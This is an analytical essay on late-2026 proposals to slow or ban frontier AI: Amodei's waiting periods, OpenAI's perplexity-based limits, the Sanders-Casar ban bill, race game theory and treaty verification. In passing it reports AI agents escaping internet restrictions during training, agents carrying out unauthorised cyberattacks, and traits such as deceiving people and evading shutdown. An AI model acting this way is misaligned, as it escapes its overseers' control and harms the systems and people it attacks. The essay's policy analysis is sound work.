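On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved from a plan for companies to a plan for Congress. He still thought that stopping development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI sets out his five principles, which would bind only frontier companies:

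1. Companies assess a model's alignment, security and monitoring whenever they start training it or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
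4. A much more capable new model may not help to improve later frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The fifth principle would make the checkpoints of the first essay law. Amodei would have a qualified agency choose the thresholds, and he proposes no values himself. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. He also wants export controls on chips to continue, so that slower American development does not let China take the lead.

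These principles go well beyond the bills before Congress, which would let officials stop a model only in an emergency. They also go beyond Anthropic's draft bill. According to Diario TI, that draft would have overridden state laws, which Amodei now wants to preserve.

### What a waiting period would do

Amodei accepts the use of AI as a research assistant but distinguishes it from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human help. The wait is meant to keep research assistance from turning into full self-improvement before people have studied the new model. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

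A hypothetical example shows the effect on the feedback loop. A company takes 8 months to build Model 1, and each new model doubles the speed of work on the next once the company uses it in research. During the wait, the company keeps using its older models, as the proposal allows. The table shows the month the company finishes each model.

| Waiting period | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
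|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| 14 days | 8 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 15.7 |
| 60 days | 8 | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| 90 days | 8 | 13.5 | 17 | 19 |

A 90-day wait delays the fourth model by four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by about three weeks. The rule causes little delay when new models speed up research only slightly, which is when it is least needed. If each new model made research only 10% faster, a 90-day wait would delay the next one by about eight days.

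Development keeps accelerating even with the longest wait, because the company can eventually use each model for research. With a 90-day wait, the company finishes model 4 before it may use model 3. Evaluators would then have to study two new models at once, and later more. A fixed wait therefore rules out an explosion within days or weeks, but it may not give people enough time if the feedback loop is strong. The agency's power to extend the wait is therefore as important as the wait's initial length.

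Companies could evade the rule. They could release a series of small upgrades, none of them "much more capable" than the last. They could also describe ordinary research as safety work, since the two overlap. A method that makes training more reliable, for example, can also make models more capable. A new model could also influence its successor indirectly, for example by writing training data or software tools that researchers later use. Embedded evaluators could look for evasion in the records of each model's work, but they would need to judge the purpose of thousands of tasks.

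A company could also legally offset the delay by buying more chips and running more copies of its older models, or by training one model during another's waiting period. The law would need to define how large an improvement triggers a wait, and to measure it from the last model that completed one, so that a company couldn't avoid the wait by making a series of small upgrades.

### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity measure

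On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They want evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes compared with people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI argues that even if alignment succeeded, something far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". Altman and Brockman also want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the test would be monitorability, which declined in OpenAI's Astra model.

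OpenAI's proposal is less complete than Amodei's. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI wants companies to agree on the standards and gives government no particular role, so its proposal has the same weakness as earlier voluntary promises.

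OpenAI suggests using perplexity to measure intelligence. Pachocki (2026) had argued for this a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reading "The doctor washed her hands" gives "her" a probability of 1/2 and "hands" a probability of 1/8. The geometric mean of these probabilities is the square root of 1/16, or 1/4. The perplexity is 1 divided by this mean, or 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

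OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of perplexity, which would be 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the better one. It tests its models on a fixed sample of company code that it excludes from their training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as the score fell, and the table adds the corresponding perplexity.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
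|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful reasoning through a chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | More advances expected, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki fears a similar leap in AI research itself, with a rush of fundamental improvements in pre-training as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with monitoring and alignment too, but not fast enough to keep up. Companies should therefore agree on a first limit and on a concrete achievement that would let them pass it, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

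One clear advantage of perplexity as a trigger is that developers can measure it during pre-training, before anyone knows what the model can do. But different companies' scores are hard to compare, because the score is an average per token and models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total of 80 on the logarithmic scale. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their scores are 0.8 and 1.0. On OpenAI's scale, that difference of 0.2 is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the models that made major advances in mathematics.

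The choice of test text matters too, because a model trained on similar code will predict OpenAI's code better. Microsoft avoided both problems by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample with the same tokens. The model scored 0.819, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, according to thezvi. That comparison required OpenAI's permission and a shared way of splitting text. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests that companies might instead measure prediction per byte, which does not depend on tokens.

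A more serious problem is that perplexity does not reflect most gains from post-training. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki admits that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's ability without improving its score. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Under a limit based on perplexity alone, they would therefore have counted as about equally capable. A company that reached such a limit could stop pre-training and keep improving its model in other ways.

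No one knows the lowest possible perplexity score either, since some text is inherently unpredictable. Pachocki expects that near this minimum, small improvements in the score will accompany large gains in ability, so a limit would have to be extremely precise. Perplexity is more useful for following one company's progress than for setting a limit for all companies. OpenAI accepts that any common limit would also need tests of what finished models can do.

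### What the companies have slowed so far

OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". The pause came after an agent escaped its internet restrictions during training. On 28 September OpenAI also stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By the end of November OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and had rated its capacity for self-improvement as high. Halting the release therefore did not keep OpenAI from building stronger models for long.

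Anthropic has postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller research projects continue. Amodei says the company wants to improve security and alignment first, and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with over 100 more to follow, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

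Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. He says that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. As the invented example showed, waiting 14 days per model makes little difference to the overall pace.

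Six weeks is also a modest delay for a company whose development has doubled in speed. If Anthropic lost six full weeks of work in a year, it would still make as much progress as it used to make in about 21 months, instead of 24. It will probably lose less, because only pre-training has stopped. Amodei calls the delay substantial compared with the leads that companies hold, since the top American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

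Some evidence suggests that the delay was not purely a sacrifice. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October investor prospectus and described it as protection against the theft of model weights. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November. According to a Swedish report, Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company said its call for pacing mainly concerned future models that could fully automate AI research.

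Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic telling investors in its prospectus that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". He concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) that the company will admit evaluators unilaterally but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. The six-week delay goes a little further than that. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Companies have shown that they can voluntarily delay a training run without collapse, but not that they will give up a lead.

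### Whether a pause would store up a sudden jump

A pause might make progress less even rather than slower. Chip factories would keep working and researchers would keep having ideas, so companies could train a much stronger model as soon as the pause ended. Suppose better chips and algorithms together make the largest possible training run 16 times as effective each year. A company that trains a new model every three months could make each run twice as effective as the last. If it paused for a year, its next run could be 16 times as effective as the one before the pause.

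This objection is serious because much of the hope for correcting mistakes depends on weaker models failing first. A sixteenfold step would skip the models whose failures might have served as a warning. It might also let several companies cross a dangerous threshold at the same time.

The example probably exaggerates the jump, because companies with no new models to sell would have less money and less reason to buy chips, and researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work. A shorter pause would also produce a smaller jump. Under the same assumptions, a six-week pause would lead to a gain of only about 1.4 times, less than one ordinary step.

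Amodei's checkpoints and waiting periods avoid most of the problem, because they slow each generation of models instead of halting development and then letting it resume. Regulators could also limit how much stronger the first model after a pause may be than the last one before it, and require companies to test several intermediate models. The objection applies most to a single long pause with a fixed end date, of the kind proposed in 2023.

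### Whether the rules would entrench today's leaders

Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, because the government would require practices the company has already adopted, while its rivals would have to change. Karpf wants regulators to enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm, without letting the industry design its own supervision. The columnist Michael Hiltzik likewise calls the industry's preferred rules "tantamount to self-regulation", in a column linked from Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

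The timing adds to the suspicion. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising a record sum of about $81 billion. Amodei published his second essay 11 days later. The share price rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and Amodei openly relies on this. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, so that those companies copy them.

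The details of his second essay weaken the charge. Smaller companies would be exempt, states could pass stricter laws, and Anthropic would remain liable for harm. A 60- to 90-day wait would also remove much of a leading company's advantage, though this would help any company that had fallen behind. Critics can reply that essays are not binding. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI thinks Anthropic's lobbyists seek only minimal oversight.

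The exemption from competition law needs the most scrutiny, because it would permit what would normally be a cartel. A government could reduce the danger by setting and publishing the limits itself, and by forbidding the companies to discuss prices or customers with each other. Anthropic's interest in such rules is a reason to check their wording, but not to reject them if they would be justified coming from an independent regulator.

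Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but ignores how to control officials with the power to shut it down. Amodei's June essay did ask for protections against political favouritism, but the objection applies to any power to block a model. Court review, published reasons and a time limit for each order would make abuse harder.

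### Whether slowing down is enough

Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but doubts that they have any force. He argues that a company could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law and revealed nothing, and that the main developers already test their models before release. The key question is whether anyone will stop a model that fails, and on what evidence. Amodei would give regulators the power to do so, but without thresholds nobody can tell how often they would use it.

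Bostrom estimates that, for people alive today, postponing superintelligence by six weeks would be worthwhile if it lowered a 10% risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. Fixing thousands of security flaws might plausibly lower the risk by that much. But a delay at one company postpones superintelligence only if that company would have built it first, and removing most of the risk would take far more than six weeks.

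Pacing also assumes that a moderate amount of extra time will be enough to solve the safety problems. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny this, and if they are right, slower development would only postpone the failure. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz asks how Anthropic would find this out, and whether it would really stop. He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every country and company joined, since much of Amodei's case against stopping rests on the fear that others would keep going.

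## Banning superintelligence and reaching international agreement

Some advocates of caution want governments to ban superintelligence, not just slow its development. As with every milder measure, a country that complied with a ban would lose out if its rivals ignored it. But it could lose much more under a ban, because whoever built superintelligence would have all the advantages of the technology.

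### Calls for a prohibition

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued for a ban in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023). He opposes AI that is both superhuman and general-purpose because he thinks people would probably lose control of it. He believes AI that people can understand and control would still bring enormous benefits.

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposed hard limits on computing power of 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations a second to run one. The speed limit is roughly the rated maximum of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Governments would verify compliance through security features in the chips. Like other computing thresholds, these limits would become less effective as algorithms improved.

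In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include Hinton and Bengio. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes this demand in its findings. These conditions make the prohibition easier to defend than a permanent ban, because they leave open the possibility of benefiting from superintelligence later. But the statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

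The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and signed by more than 200 prominent people, is more modest than a ban on superintelligence. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. Suggested examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval. Rivals could accept such limits and still compete in everything else.

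Governments are very unlikely to meet the deadline. In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States. According to Stan (2026), *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban building and deploying such systems, and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*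 reports that it would also ban owning and funding them.

The bill also targets "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions. HK01 adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

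A temporary pause would cover less capable systems, applying to any AI system whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that officials would adjust every year. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that during the pause developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones. Read literally, this would also stop a developer from retraining a model to fix a safety fault. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would cover models well below today's frontier.

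The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Unlike the European restrictions on GM crops, it would have a condition for ending. But the president would choose the department's head, and could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by quickly appointing people who wanted weak rules.

After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. The emergency bills do not require such advance permission. The department would also monitor frontier systems for as long as they exist and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal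 Agency*. A developer might therefore be able to keep a model by removing the forbidden ability.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees without decision-making power could face a 10-year ban from the industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. That threat would matter even to the largest developers, unlike a fine of $1 million.

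### A system that is superhuman in most fields but not all

Suppose a system beats the best human experts at algebra, geometry, statistics, programming, translation and medical diagnosis, but does worse than ordinary professionals at negotiation, teaching, laboratory work and planning over many months. It would probably count as superintelligent under the bill because it beats people in six of the ten fields, although the usual definition requires superiority in nearly all mental tasks. But if officials counted algebra, geometry and statistics as one field, the system would beat people in only four of eight, which is not "most", so whether someone goes to prison could depend on how officials group the fields.

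The system is also less dangerous than the count suggests because it is weak at long-term planning. A system that was superhuman only at hacking, persuasion and planning would exceed people in far fewer fields, but it might be able to disempower them. If so, the bill's other test would cover it. Nobody could safely test that ability in full, so regulators would have to infer it from smaller experiments.

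The wording is already narrower than in the sponsors' first version. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar first proposed banning systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a "broad range" of tasks, which could have covered models already on sale. The sponsors' description of the later version still does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert. If it is with an average person, some existing models might qualify.

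The list of precursor characteristics may matter more than the definition of superintelligence. OpenAI's agents carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in July 2026, so a ban on AIs that do this would cover them regardless of how many fields they had mastered. A law based on such characteristics would be easier to apply, because evaluators can test for many of them. But the list would need careful limits, because almost any capable chatbot can deceive people, for instance when it plays a bluffing game.

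### The bill after the midterm elections

When the sponsors introduced the bill, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that it had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the commerce committee, and the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the oversight committee. Democrats won both chambers in November. The day after the election, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who had helped introduce the House bill, called for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda "on day 1".

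The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Sanders told the Senate in early December that he looked forward to passing such legislation. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that he "would rather be safe than sorry". Without Republican votes, the new Democratic majority cannot pass most bills in the Senate or override a veto. Trump has issued an executive order ruling out mandatory licensing of new models before release, so a ban is very unlikely while he is president.

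Support beyond the party's progressive wing is also uncertain. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. She also reports that voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. Those votes are weaker evidence of support for a ban, because opponents of data centres also worry about electricity bills and noise, as Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* points out.

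Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs. One person who replied to Ansari's post said he had terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider because AI-powered research might save his life. Much medical software would fall below the computing threshold, but a ban could still delay cures that depend on more powerful systems.

### The race as a game

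The most common objection to a national ban is that other countries would continue developing superintelligence. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Trump calls AI a race and says that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

A simple game shows when racing makes sense. Two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60. If one country builds superintelligence safely, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. If there is a catastrophe, both countries lose 100, whoever causes it. The table gives the expected result for one country at two levels of danger, using these invented values.

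| Its choice | Danger 10%, rival holds back | Danger 10%, rival races | Danger 30%, rival holds back | Danger 30%, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | −10 | 60 | −30 |
| Race | 80 | 35 | 40 | 5 |

If the danger is 10%, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 35, although both would have got 60 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back would not solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

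At a danger of 30%, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is a mutual race, since neither country wants to stop alone. Each should hold back only if it thinks the other is less than about 36% likely to race. The game changes from one type to the other at a danger of 20%. Evidence about how dangerous superintelligence is can therefore make an agreement possible even if neither government becomes more generous.

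The game assumes that a second racer doesn't add to the danger. If it did, because both countries cut corners, a country could be better off holding back even while the other raced. If the danger is 30% with one racer, it would have to rise above about 53% with two for this to be true. People who think, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it see no prize to win.

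A country that believes it is well ahead is harder to persuade. Suppose it thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a mutual race. If the danger is 10%, racing is worth 62 to it and mutual restraint is worth 60, so it would refuse even an agreement that nobody could break. Trump claims that the United States leads China "by a lot". If he is right and the danger is low, better inspections alone would not persuade his government to agree. It would have to see more danger or gain something else from the deal.

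The threat of sabotage can also change the payoffs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicted that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to take control of the world with AI, and that fear of sabotage could deter such attempts. Deterrence of this kind needs no treaty, but a government that misjudged a rival's progress might start a war. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has since warned that it is hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", as Giella reports.

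### What verification changes

Verification makes cheating less attractive if it reveals the cheating in time for the other country to respond. In the game with a 10% danger, a country that secretly races gets 80 if nobody notices, but only 35 if its rival notices early and joins the race on equal terms. Cheating is then worse than restraint if the chance of early detection is above about 44%. If a detected cheater also lost 20 to trade sanctions, a 31% chance would be enough. Inspections can therefore deter cheating even if they miss some violations, provided they catch the others early.

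In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compares the agreements he wants to those of the Cold War. The Cold War agreements show how much verification matters. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's bases, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. But the United States left the missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

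Chips are the easiest part of AI to track. A few companies design the most advanced ones, and a few factories make them. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and record where they go. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they need a lot of electricity and cooling.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Countries would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors could monitor. A cluster of 16 H100s running at a typical 40% of its rated speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing AI.

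The table compares the treaty's limit with the other proposals. It assumes that each chip runs at the same 40% of its rated speed.

| Proposal | Training operations | Rule above that number | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's 2025 essay | 10²⁷ | Forbidden | About 290,000 |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ | Paused, then allowed with a charter | About 2,900 |
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Forbidden | About 290 |

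Satellite images and electricity records would reveal a site with 290,000 chips, but 290 chips could fit inside an ordinary office building. Enforcing the draft treaty would therefore depend on knowing where nearly all the chips are, and governments would have to find those that companies bought before the tracking began.

Checking what known chips are used for is harder than counting them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would also keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check that the record could have produced the snapshots. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's chips, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one used in that run. The method doesn't cover chips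 in an undeclared building.

Inspectors could not reliably detect a better algorithm developed on a small computer, or a stolen copy of a model's weights. They might also struggle to distinguish some post-training from ordinary use, since both involve a model producing large amounts of text. The draft treaty would outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Enforcing that rule would take interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Its drafters think the treaty would work technically if countries adopted it now, but they accept that the political will does not exist and that new methods of building AI could weaken it.

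More openness can sometimes increase danger. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that gain speed by neglecting safety. In their model, the danger increased when teams knew more about one another's abilities, because teams in a close race took more risks. Inspectors should therefore report whether a country is complying, without revealing how good its AI systems are.

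### Diplomacy between Washington and Beijing

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Washington in September 2026. Axios reported that the two governments then agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The incident channel could be valuable even between governments that distrust each other. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion five days before it learned whose agents were responsible. If escaped agents attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might assume that the American government had ordered the attack. A quick admission could prevent retaliation. But the channel would not limit what either country builds.

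The American government calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but they are not necessarily about superintelligence in the usual sense. Trump has told officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents because he thinks "artificial" makes AI sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* suggests that he did not know the term had a specific meaning. His promise to "encourage" superintelligence may therefore refer to AI in general, though it leaves little room for a ban.

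Beijing is more favourable to international rules. It wants the United Nations to have a central role, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. But its proposals are mainly about common standards and wider access to the technology, not limits on how capable AI may become. China also objects to American export controls on chips. Amodei wants to keep these controls, and Sanders and Casar would use them to stop other countries from building superintelligence. The controls leave fewer advanced chips in China for inspectors to track, but they also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which would be harder for outsiders to monitor.

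The two governments have agreed on one limit. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader gave up anything he wanted, and the statement did not provide for inspections. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants a deal with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be a more realistic next step than a ban. In 2027 Britain could seek wider support as chair of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries.

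### Surveillance and the power of states

A ban would not at first require governments to watch everyone who owns a computer, as critics fear. A single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would need about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so inspectors could ignore home computers and most businesses. They would need records of chip sales and access to large data centres, which is much less intrusive than reading people's messages.

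The surveillance would have to grow as algorithms improved. If efficiency kept tripling every year, then five years from now a single chip with enough memory could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁵-operation model in a little over three years. Governments would then have to watch far more people, suppress research into better algorithms, or let the ban weaken. Banning that research would slow the improvement, but it could make scientists criminals for publishing ideas that are also useful in medicine or engineering.

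A ban would also give officials great power over a valuable technology. They could grant charters to political allies, or forbid companies to build superintelligence while an army did so in secret. Joint inspections would help prevent secret military projects, because each country would have a strong reason to expose the other's. Courts and published rules could limit favouritism, but they would do little in a country whose courts obey its rulers.

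Without a ban, whoever first controlled a superintelligence might gain far more power than any inspectorate could, and might use it for the surveillance that critics of a ban fear. A ban limited to very large training runs would probably threaten freedom less than an uncontrolled race if superintelligence is close, though it would create powerful institutions before they are needed if superintelligence is far away. Legislators could reduce the danger of permanent surveillance by making the ban expire every few years unless they voted to renew it.
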